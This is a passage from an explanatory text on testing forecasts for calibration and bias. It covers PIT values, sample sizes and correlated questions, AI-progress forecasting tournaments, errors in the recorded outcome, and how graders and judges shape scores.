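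Testing each group separately for bias also wastes information. In the table, the 10-point gap is at most 1.6 standard errors in any one group, but 2.4 standard errors over all the questions. Running many separate tests makes a false alarm more likely. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, but this makes real errors harder to detect.

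### The probability integral transform

For numerical forecasts that give a whole distribution, testers use the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a time horizon of 20 hours or less, and the horizon turns out to be 20 hours, the PIT value is 0.9.

A calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because outcomes should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a U-shaped histogram of these values usually means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump-shaped one means that they may be too wide, and a triangular one means bias. If the values pile up near 1, outcomes keep landing at the top of the predicted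 range, so the forecasts are too low.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* measures how far the PIT values are from an even spread. Suppose ten forecasts have PIT values of 0.35, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. An even spread would put 55% of the values below 0.55, but only one of the ten is below it, so the gap at that point is 45 percentage points. This is the largest gap anywhere in the range, so it is the one the test uses. With ten independent values from a calibrated forecaster, a gap above 41 points would occur one time in twenty, so the test rejects calibration.

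A rejection does not show what went wrong. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, point out that tests of this kind check at once whether the values are evenly spread and whether they are independent of each other. They recommend plotting a histogram to check the spread and measuring the correlation between successive values to check independence. Passing the test can also mislead, since forecasts that are too low on some subjects and too high on others can produce an even spread when pooled.

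### How many questions a test needs

A forecast can miss by a lot on a single question even when its probability is exactly right. If an event has a 50% chance, a forecast of 50% misses by 50 points whether or not the event happens. For $n$ such independent questions, the standard error of the average signed miss is $50/\sqrt n$ points. The table shows how often a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a bias of 10 points.

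| Independent questions | Standard error in points | Chance of detecting a 10-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 15% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 29% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 52% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 81% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 98% |

With 20 questions, the test would miss the bias about six times out of seven. You would need about 200 to have a good chance of finding it. Detecting a bias of 20 points takes only a quarter as many, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the bias.

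The test needs fewer questions when the events have chances near 10% or 90%, because the misses vary less. About 70 questions then give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Numerical forecasts can need even fewer. If someone predicts benchmark scores and the misses have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 20 questions are enough.

It also takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulates a perfect forecaster and a noisy one who answer the same questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster came out significantly better less than half the time.

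### When questions share a cause

All of these numbers apply only to independent questions, and questions about AI are not independent. If AI improves faster than people expected, models will probably exceed the forecasts in mathematics, programming and reading alike.

A test for bias can be badly misleading if it assumes that outcomes are independent. As an extreme example, suppose AI progress over the next two years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and scores on 20 benchmarks will each pass some threshold if and only if it is fast. A forecaster who gives each score a 50% chance of passing is perfectly calibrated. If progress is fast, all 20 scores pass. The chance of that was one in two, but someone who assumes independence would calculate it as less than one in a million and wrongly conclude that the forecaster was far too pessimistic.

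Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses on any two questions, then $n$ questions are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to safety tests of AI, in which many of the prompts are variations on a few templates. The same arithmetic applies to forecasting questions.

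| Correlation between misses | Worth of 20 questions | Worth of 100 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If questions have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3 to 0.5, twenty of them carry as much information as two or three independent questions. Adding another eighty hardly helps, because the effective number of questions approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows.

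Estimating $\rho$ requires data from several periods, because within one period a shared surprise looks exactly like a bias. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the standard adjustment for reading tests with several questions on each passage. The adjustment treats the passages rather than the questions as independent units, so perfectly correlated questions about one passage count as a single observation. Forecasts that all concern the same two years of AI progress are like a test with only one passage, so the adjustment has only one independent unit and nothing to compare it with.

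*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends scoring forecasters over several separate periods for this reason. It also warns that contests reward gambling when their questions are related. A forecaster who bets everything on one guess about the world will do very well or very badly on all the related questions, and very good results win contests. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

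*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) tested surveys of economic forecasters that began in 1968 and found a strong tendency to underestimate inflation. The surveys covered many quarters, but much of the evidence for this bias comes from the two surges in inflation in the 1970s.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The forecasts were Metaculus's own combined predictions when each question closed.

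Prieto calculated a PIT value for every question, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the questions together found no evidence of bias, but the result changed when the questions were divided into four categories.

| Category | Example | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of AI | Progress underestimated |
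| Computing power | Performance of chips per dollar | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | New papers in a branch of AI | Progress overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, consistent with no bias |

The pooled test passed partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The test was also not very sensitive. With 69 independent values, it rejects calibration only if the largest gap exceeds about 16 percentage points, and the values are dependent, which weakens the evidence further.

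The opposite errors also show that the pace of AI progress does not move every question about AI in the same direction. Errors are probably most closely related within a category. For example, graphics chips became scarce and expensive during the pandemic, and that one shock would have made many forecasts of computing power per dollar too optimistic. If a single shared cause explained the errors in each category, the tournament produced about four independent results, not 69. Prieto found a statistically significant difference between benchmarks and the other categories, with some doubt about the economic indicators, but the calculation treated the questions as independent.

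Some categories are also weak evidence about AI. Prieto notes that the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run numerical simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The safest reading is that the Metaculus forecasts underestimated benchmark scores in this period, but the tournament does not show that they overestimated the usefulness of AI.

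The forecasts also seemed overconfident. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many outcomes should fall in the second range as in the first.

The average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The low average shows that these forecasts were less informative than usual, but not that they were biased, since harder questions would also lower the average. Many of the questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site, although Prieto found no relation between score and the time from closing to resolution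 within the tournament.

An earlier Metaculus series on AI did better, averaging 1.766 on its numerical questions, and Prieto found no evidence of bias there either. Only 34 of its questions had resolved, 23 of them yes-or-no. Even if those 23 were independent and had probabilities near 50%, a test would detect a 10-point bias only about one time in six.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

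The 2022 tournament on existential risks, from which many experts dropped out, also included short-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October, and 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

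| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The more closely the questions are related, the weaker this evidence of bias is. Suppose each figure is the chance the group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A calibrated group's figures would average 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of averaging 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, and a 1 in 25 chance of averaging 24.6% or less, as the other group did. If a single surprise moved all four equally, those chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4.

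The real figures lie somewhere between these extremes. The superforecasters were probably biased against fast progress on benchmarks. The experts may have been biased too, but calibrated forecasts and one moderately surprising period could also explain their results.

The experts' better figures do not prove that they judge technology better. In the same tournament, experts on climate technology did worse than the superforecasters because they expected more progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups were more optimistic than the superforecasters,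 and this made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suits such rules. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

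A third exercise gave a similar result for benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated. This evidence is only partly independent of the two tournaments, because the years overlap and MATH was again one of the benchmarks.

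The forecasts in all three exercises mostly predate the spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so they are evidence of how people forecast AI at that time. In Steinhardt's second year, the machine-learning researchers were already better calibrated, so raising today's forecasts by a fixed amount because the 2022 forecasts were too low could overcorrect. Later surveys are a better guide because they cover newer periods.

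Short-range accuracy also did not show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030.

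## What errors in the recorded outcome do to a score

The tests in the previous section assume that the record is correct. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, point out that most methods of checking forecasts make the same assumption, whether or not they state it. When the record contains errors, a good forecaster can look biased, and a bad forecaster can outscore a good one. Scorers can correct some of these distortions if they know enough about the errors.

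### Yes-or-no events

Suppose an organiser asks which of 1,000 companies will use AI to prepare their accounts next year, and settles the questions by reading what the companies publish. Some companies that use AI won't mention it, and a few that don't use it will claim to. Let $b$ be the share of true events that the record misses, and $a$ the share of non-events that it wrongly includes. If the true frequency is $p$, the recorded frequency is

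$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If $p = 0.8$, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$, then 800 of 1,000 companies use AI. Of those, 640 say so, and 10 of the 200 non-users also claim to use it. The recorded total is therefore 650 users, or 65%. A forecaster who gave every company an 80% chance was perfectly calibrated, but looks overconfident by 15 points.

With the same error rates, the apparent error changes with the true frequency.

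| Forecast and true frequency | Recorded frequency | Apparent error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | −4 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 42.5% | +7.5 |
| 80% | 65% | +15 |
| 95% | 76% | +19 |

The formula rearranges to $q = a + (1-a-b)p$, a straight line with a slope of 0.75. On a reliability diagram, this line looks like overconfidence. It crosses the diagonal at $a/(a+b)$, or 20% here.

False records do the most harm when events are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 companies used AI for their accounts, the record would correctly list 80 of them as users and wrongly list 495 other companies. The recorded rate would be 5.75%, so a correct forecast of 1% would look almost six times too low.

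A proper scoring rule doesn't protect against these errors, because it rewards honest forecasts only of the outcome used for scoring. When scored against the record, a forecast $x$ has an expected Brier score of $(x-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $x = q$. In the example, a forecast of 65% therefore gets the best expected score, even though the best forecast of the true outcome is 80%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the truth | Expected Brier score against the record |
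|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| 65% | 0.183 | 0.228 |

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) identifies this problem in weather forecasting, and a related one that arises when the quality of the record changes over time. Suppose the organiser starts searching more thoroughly and misses 5% of the users instead of 20%. The expected score of the 80% forecast improves from 0.250 to 0.178, although the forecaster has changed nothing. A real decline in skill over the same period could go unnoticed.

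### Surrogate scores

If the organiser knows $a$ and $b$, there is a remedy. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), Liu, Wang and Chen adapt a method from machine learning, where researchers often have to train models on wrongly labelled data. Let $S_1$ be the score that the forecast would get if the event happened, and $S_0$ the score if it didn't, under any strictly proper scoring rule. The *surrogate score* is

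$$\frac{(1-a)S_1 - bS_0}{1-a-b} \text{ if the record says yes, and } \frac{(1-b)S_0 - aS_1}{1-a-b} \text{ if it says no.}$$

To see why this works, suppose the event really happened. The record says yes with probability $1-b$ and no with probability $b$, so the expected surrogate score is

$$\frac{(1-b)\left[(1-a)S_1 - bS_0\right] + b\left[(1-b)S_0 - aS_1\right]}{1-a-b} = \frac{(1-a-b)S_1}{1-a-b} = S_1$$

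The $S_0$ terms cancel, leaving the score that a perfect record would have given. The same algebra gives $S_0$ if the event didn't happen. The surrogate score is therefore right on average whether or not the event happened, so forecasters can again expect the best score by reporting their honest probability of the event itself.

For the 80% forecast, the Brier scores are $S_1 = 0.04$ and $S_0 = 0.64$. The surrogate score is −0.12 when the recorded outcome is yes and 0.68 when it is no. An ordinary Brier score can't be negative, so a single surrogate score means little by itself. The recorded outcome is yes 65% of the time, so the surrogate score averages 0.65 × (−0.12) + 0.35 × 0.68 = 0.16, the same as the average Brier score against the true outcomes. The 65% forecast averages 0.183, so the 80% forecast again scores better.

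The correction increases the variance of the scores. It divides the difference between the two possible scores by $1-a-b$, so the surrogate scores are 0.80 apart, while the Brier scores are 0.60 apart. In the example, the variance of a single score is about 2.5 times what it would be with a perfect record, so the organiser needs about 2.5 times as many questions for the same precision. With error rates of 30% and 40%, the organiser would need about 17 times as many. When $a + b = 1$, a yes is equally likely to be recorded whether or not the event happened, so no correction is possible.

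### Finding the error rates

The correction also depends on having the right error rates. Solving the formula for the true frequency gives

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

With a recorded frequency of 65% and the correct error rates, the corrected frequency is 80%. If the organiser believed the record missed only 10% of users, the corrected frequency would be 71%, and the 80% forecasts would still look overconfident. If the organiser believed it missed 30%, the corrected frequency would be 92%, and the same forecasts would look much too cautious. The surrogate score would then reward forecasters for reporting 71% in the first case and 92% in the second.

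*Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* describes a method for weather forecasts that takes the error rates from gold-standard data or expert opinion. The organiser in the example could contact a calibration sample of 100 companies known to use AI and find that the record had missed 20 of them. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the 20% is about 8 points either way, so the true frequency could be from 72% to 90%, even if the organiser knew the false-record rate exactly and had no doubt about the 65%.

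Organisers may be able to estimate the rates without ever learning the truth. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* shows how to do this with three reports on each event. If the reporters have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the three reports will agree less often the more mistakes they make. Write $\bar p$ for the share of all the events that really happened. The proportions of events for which one given report, two given reports and all three say yes are then

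$$\bar p(1-b)^k + (1-\bar p)a^k \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3$$

These three equations contain three unknowns. If 60% of events happen and the error rates are 5% and 20%, the proportions are 50%, 38.5% and 30.7%, and the organiser can work backwards from them. However, reporters who were usually wrong would produce the same proportions if 40% of events happened, so the organiser needs one more piece of information, such as whether more than half of the events happened.

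Comparing the reporters reveals their error rates here only because we assume that they err independently and at the same rates. Without such assumptions, comparing flawed measures can't reveal their biases, as noted earlier. If all three reporters had copied the same press release, they would always agree, and the equations would give error rates of zero however wrong the press release was.

### Numerical outcomes

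Suppose the recorded outcome $r$ is the true outcome $t$ plus noise that has an average of zero, a variance of $\omega^2$ and no connection with the forecast or the truth. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is then

$$E(f-r)^2 = E(f-t)^2 + \omega^2$$

The noise adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected score. If two forecasters have mean squared errors of 4 and 9 against the truth, and the noise has a variance of 25, they will average 29 and 34 against the record. The better forecaster is still ahead by 5 on average, but individual scores vary more, so it takes more questions to be sure who is better. The noise also doesn't change the expected values of the mean signed error or of the slope and intercept in Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression.

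Other measures of error can reverse the ranking. Suppose an AI system's true time horizon is 10 hours, and a noisy test reports 6 hours with 80% probability and 26 hours with 20% probability. The test is right on average, since 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26 = 10. Here is how a perfect forecast compares with one that is 4 hours too low.

| Forecast | Absolute error, truth | Absolute error, record | Squared error, truth | Squared error, record |
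|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 64 |
| 6 hours | 4 | 4.0 | 16 | 80 |

The absolute error is lowest at the median of the record, which is 6 hours, but the true value is the record's mean, so the worse forecast gets the better score. The squared error is lowest at the mean, so it ranks the forecasts correctly.

Taking logarithms before squaring the error doesn't solve the problem. A record that is right on average in hours is too low on average in log hours, and the best-scoring forecast in the example would be about 8 hours. Conversely, if the errors averaged zero on a log scale, the record would be too high on average in hours. "Unbiased" therefore has to mean unbiased on the scale used to score the forecasts.

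Economists have studied this problem closely because investors need forecasts of *volatility*, the variance of a share's returns, which nobody can observe even afterwards. A common proxy is the square of the day's return, which is right on average if the mean return is zero but is extremely noisy. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2007) works out which forecast would get the best expected score under various measures of error. The table gives some of these forecasts for normally distributed returns, as multiples of the true variance, so 1 means that the true variance scores best.

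| Measure of error | Proxy: squared daily return | Proxy: sum of squared 5-minute returns |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Squared proportional error | 3.00 | 1.03 |

With the daily proxy, a forecaster judged on absolute error should forecast less than half the true variance, and one judged on squared proportional error should forecast three times the true variance. Real returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution, which can make the distortion worse. In one such case that Patton considered, the multiple for squared proportional error rises from three to six. This distortion helps explain why studies that used several measures of error often disagreed about which volatility model was best. Many economists had chosen measures such as absolute error because they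 wanted a few extreme days to matter less.

The 5-minute proxy almost eliminates the problem, at least in Patton's simple model, where volatility stays constant during the day and prices never jump. A less noisy record therefore helps even when the measure of error is poorly chosen.

*QLIKE*, the other measure that passes, is $\ln f + r/f$. The squared error multiplies out to $f^2 - 2fr + r^2$, where $r^2$ is the same for every forecaster. Apart from that term, the record $r$ enters both measures linearly, so unbiased noise averages out. Hansen and Lunde had already shown that noise cannot change the ranking if the second derivative of the error measure with respect to the record doesn't depend on the forecast. Patton found the general form of every smooth measure with this property. Among these, only the squared error depends solely on the difference between forecast and record, and only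 QLIKE depends solely on their ratio, apart from constants that don't affect rankings.

Two protected measures can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Patton compared two simple forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares over 2,500 days: an average over the previous 60 days, and RiskMetrics, which gives more weight to recent days. QLIKE favoured RiskMetrics, and the difference was significant when the proxy used intraday returns. The squared error slightly favoured the 60-day average, but not significantly. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, found that two protected measures can even produce completely contradictory rankings. Protected measures ensure that noise doesn't change the expected ranking, but someone still has to decide which kinds of error matter most.

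### Forecasts of whole distributions

When a forecast gives a whole distribution, noise in the record makes good forecasts look too narrow. Suppose the true temperature is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 3. A poor thermometer adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so the readings have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. A perfect forecaster's 80% range contains the true temperature 80% of the time but the reading only 56% of the time.

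Scoring against the readings therefore rewards forecasters for making their ranges too wide. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithmic score against a reading $y$ is

$$\ln\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

Ferro's correction subtracts the variance of the noise from the squared miss, giving $(y-\mu)^2 - \omega^2$. Noise adds $\omega^2$ to the squared miss on average, so the corrected score has the same average as a score against the true temperature. Ferro also gives corrections for events that fall into categories, and tries the approach on forecasts of tornadoes and of ice forming on aircraft.

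Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, start instead from what the reading reveals about the truth. Given a reading, they work out the probability of each possible true temperature, and then average the ordinary score over those temperatures. If the truth has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the best estimate of the truth after a reading of $y$ is

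$$\bar y = \frac{\omega^2\mu_0 + \sigma_0^2 y}{\sigma_0^2+\omega^2}$$

and the remaining variance is $v = \sigma_0^2\omega^2/(\sigma_0^2+\omega^2)$. Their score replaces $(y-\mu)^2$ with $(\bar y-\mu)^2 + v$.

The table compares the perfect forecast with one that has the right mean but a standard deviation of 5. Lower scores are better.

| Standard deviation of forecast | Average score, truth | Average score, readings | Average score, either correction |
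|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 2.52 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| 5 degrees | 2.71 | 3.03 | 2.71 |

The uncorrected score favours the wider forecast, while both corrections rank the perfect forecast above it. The two corrections can give very different scores for a single reading. If the thermometer shows 30 degrees, the perfect forecast has a squared error of 100. Ferro's correction lowers this to 84, giving a score of 6.68. Bessac and Naveau's method attributes most of the error to noise, estimating a true temperature of 23.6 degrees with a remaining variance of 5.76, and gives a score of 3.06.

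Naveau and Bessac proved in their earlier paper that their score never has a higher variance than Ferro's. For the perfect forecaster in this example, the variance of their score is about 60 times lower. The difference is unusually large because the thermometer is so bad.

However, Bessac and Naveau's method requires knowing the distributions of both the true temperature and the noise. Suppose the climate has warmed and the true mean is now 26 degrees, but the scorer still assumes 20. The estimated temperatures will average only 22.2 degrees, so an outdated forecast of 20 will score better than a correct forecast of 26. Ferro's correction uses only the variance of the noise, so it would rank them correctly. If a quantity is rising quickly, the higher variance of Ferro's score may be worth accepting.

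Bessac and Naveau also scored forecasts of wind speed at a station in Wisconsin in January 2012. The average logarithmic score was 1.97 against the raw measurements, 1.81 after their correction, and 1.76 against an ideal record. The ideal record came from a statistical model of the wind rather than better instruments, so the comparison only partly checks the method.

Another approach is to add the noise to the forecast. The forecaster states a distribution for the true temperature, and the scorer widens its standard deviation from 3 to 5 before comparing it with the reading. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that forecasters then get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as they would without measurement error. They also show that an earlier attempt to allow for measurement error failed because it blurred the observation instead of the forecast, which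 let forecasters improve their scores by widening their forecasts. Scores still depend on the quality of the record when the noise is added to the forecast. The perfect forecaster would average 3.03 in the example, and would appear to improve with a better thermometer.

### Revised economic figures

Patton mentions the growth of gross domestic product (GDP) as another outcome that nobody observes directly. Forecasters may want to predict true growth, but they can check their forecasts only against the announced rate. Statistical agencies publish an early estimate and revise it as more data arrive, so the same quarter has several recorded growth rates.

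Whether a forecaster appears biased can depend on whether the forecasts are scored against first estimates or revised figures. Suppose someone's growth forecasts for 20 quarters average 2.0%, the first estimates average 2.1%, and the revised figures average 2.6%. If the individual misses are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point in both cases, the standard error of the average miss is 0.22 points. The forecasts are too low by an average of 0.1 points against the first estimates, which is less than half a standard error, and by 0.6 points against the revised figures, which is about 2.7 standard errors.

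| Record | Average growth | Mean signed error | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 0.4 |
| Revised figures | 2.6% | −0.6 points | 2.7 |

The forecasts show no sign of bias when scored against the first estimates, but strong evidence of bias when scored against the revised figures. Both results can be correct. If the forecasters were asked to predict the first estimate, their forecasts were good. If they were asked to predict true growth, their forecasts were probably too low, provided the revisions brought the figures closer to the truth. In that case, the first estimates had a measurement bias of about −0.5 points, which hid nearly all the forecast bias.

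Scoring a forecast against the latest figures isn't always fairer. An agency may change its definition of GDP as well as collect more data, and then the latest figures measure something the forecaster never tried to predict. A revision can also change the starting point of a forecast. Suppose an agency published last year's GDP as $1,000 billion, and a forecaster predicted 3% growth, to $1,030 billion. The agency then finds some activity it had overlooked and raises the figures for both years by 2%, to $1,020 billion and $1,050.6 billion. The forecast of GDP now looks $20.6 billion too low, even though GDP grew by 3% as predicted.

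A scorer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the figures available at the time of each forecast, scoring against more than one release, and reporting whether the conclusion changes. These steps also apply to METR's revised time horizons.

### When the bias of the record is unknown

All of these corrections need either noise that averages out to zero or error rates that someone has estimated. A constant, unknown measurement bias is different. If the record is too high by $c$ on average, in addition to the noise, the expected squared error becomes

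$$E(f-r)^2 = E(f-t)^2 - 2cB_F + c^2 + \omega^2$$

where $B_F$ is the forecast bias. The last two terms are the same for everyone, but $-2cB_F$ is not. It improves the score of any forecaster whose bias has the same sign as the record's, as long as $c$ isn't zero.

Suppose the recorded outcome is always 5 points too high. One forecaster is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 9 against the truth. Another is equally consistent but always 5 points higher, so their mean squared error is 34. Ignoring noise in the record, the unbiased forecaster scores 34 against it and the biased one scores 9.

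*Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* (Nagata and Oya, 2012) shows that a biased proxy can rank forecasts incorrectly even under the measures that Patton proved rank them correctly despite noise. This matters in practice because, as Andersen, Bollerslev and Meddahi point out, the mechanics of trading distort returns over very short intervals and bias the volatility estimates built from them. Sampling prices more often reduces the noise but can make the bias worse.

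Bessac and Naveau assume for simplicity that the truth and the record have the same mean. They note that their model can easily allow for a difference, but the scorer would have to know its size. If the thermometer in the example also read 2 degrees too high and nobody knew, Ferro's correction would remove the effect of the noise but not the 2-degree error. A forecaster who predicted a mean of 22 would then average 2.52, a lower and therefore better score than the 2.74 of one who correctly predicted 20. Taking more readings would not fix this, and would make the scorer more confident in the wrong forecaster.

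## Outcomes settled by judges and outcomes that never arrive

Some outcomes have to be judged by people, such as whether a government nearly fell or whether an AI system writes as well as a novelist. The verdict becomes the recorded outcome, so any bias among the judges is measurement bias. For questions about the distant future, or about what a different policy would have done, there is no verdict, so researchers have tried scoring forecasts against one another.

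### Forecasters' defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts were overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. According to LeCompte's review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, the open-minded and self-critical "foxes" consistently forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who held to a doctrine and predicted too much change.

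Many experts objected to their scores, so Tetlock rescored the forecasts as if the objections were valid. The table shows simplified versions of four adjustments. In the last three rows, a forecaster gave an 80% chance that a government would fall, but it survived, which gives a Brier score of 0.64.

| Defence | Adjustment | Simplified rescoring | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My questions were harder" | Difficulty | Compare with always forecasting the overall frequency | Depends on the questions |
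| "It was the right mistake to make" | Value | Halve the penalty for false alarms | 0.32 |
| "I was right and your record is wrong" | Controversy | Give the opposite verdict a weight of 25% | 0.49 |
| "It almost happened" or "it will happen yet" | Fuzzy-set | Count the outcome as 0.25 instead of 0 | 0.30 |

The difficulty adjustment can reverse a ranking. Suppose a specialist in close elections has an average Brier score of 0.20 on questions where half the events happened, and a specialist in coups averages 0.08 on questions where a tenth did. Always forecasting the overall frequency would have scored 0.25 on the elections and 0.09 on the coups. The election specialist beat that baseline by 20% and the coup specialist by 11%.

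The value adjustment accommodates people who would rather give a false warning of war than miss a real one. Announcing it in advance would be dangerous because the score would no longer be proper. If false alarms counted half as much as misses, someone who believed the chance of war was 30% would get the best expected score by saying 46%. Applying the adjustment after the forecasts are in avoids this problem.

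The controversy adjustment resembles the previous section's corrections for a faulty record, except that the person questioning the record is the forecaster who lost points. The fuzzy-set adjustment accepts the record but gives partial credit for a near miss.

Counting near misses as partial successes makes up for a forecaster's overconfidence only if the misses were very close. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, another gives each a 70% chance, and 70 happen. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.21, where lower is better. If both experts get the same credit for near misses, their scores would be equal only if each of the 30 events that didn't happen counted as a third of a success. If only 15 were near misses, each would have to count as two-thirds.

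Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that none of Tetlock's attempts to help the hedgehogs closed the gap between them and the foxes. The experts also often used the near-miss defence for themselves, but almost none asked for the same leniency towards others whose predictions had failed.

### Who does the grading

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in a book published a decade earlier. In 2010 he graded 147 of them and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later recruited volunteers to grade 172 predictions from the same book, and only about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Some of the difference may come from how each list divided the text into predictions. The volunteers also knew whose predictions they were grading, so their figure isn't neutral either. Still, the 44-point gap is far larger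 than most forecast biases anyone would hope to detect with such a record.

Even a grader with nothing at stake has to make debatable choices. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones and warned that it is hard and subjective to say when AI first achieved something. Alexander judged that AI had reached 11 of them. According to the list for the 2022 survey, which had three judges, AI had reached nine, all but transcribing speech as well as a human and building a 3D model from a video.

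A small change in dating can also change a verdict. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Alexander dated the achievement to 2023 and called the forecast exactly right. A grader who dated it to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have called the forecast a year too late. The researchers surveyed in 2022 may not have accepted the judges' verdicts. All three judges agreed that in 2019 AI had played poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the survey's median forecast for that milestone was 2027. The respondents either hadn't heard of the result, misread the question, or had a stricter standard.

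Graders also have to choose how much credit to give a partly correct prediction. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It reports a success rate of 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials earn half a point. The table also shows the rate if partials earn a full point.

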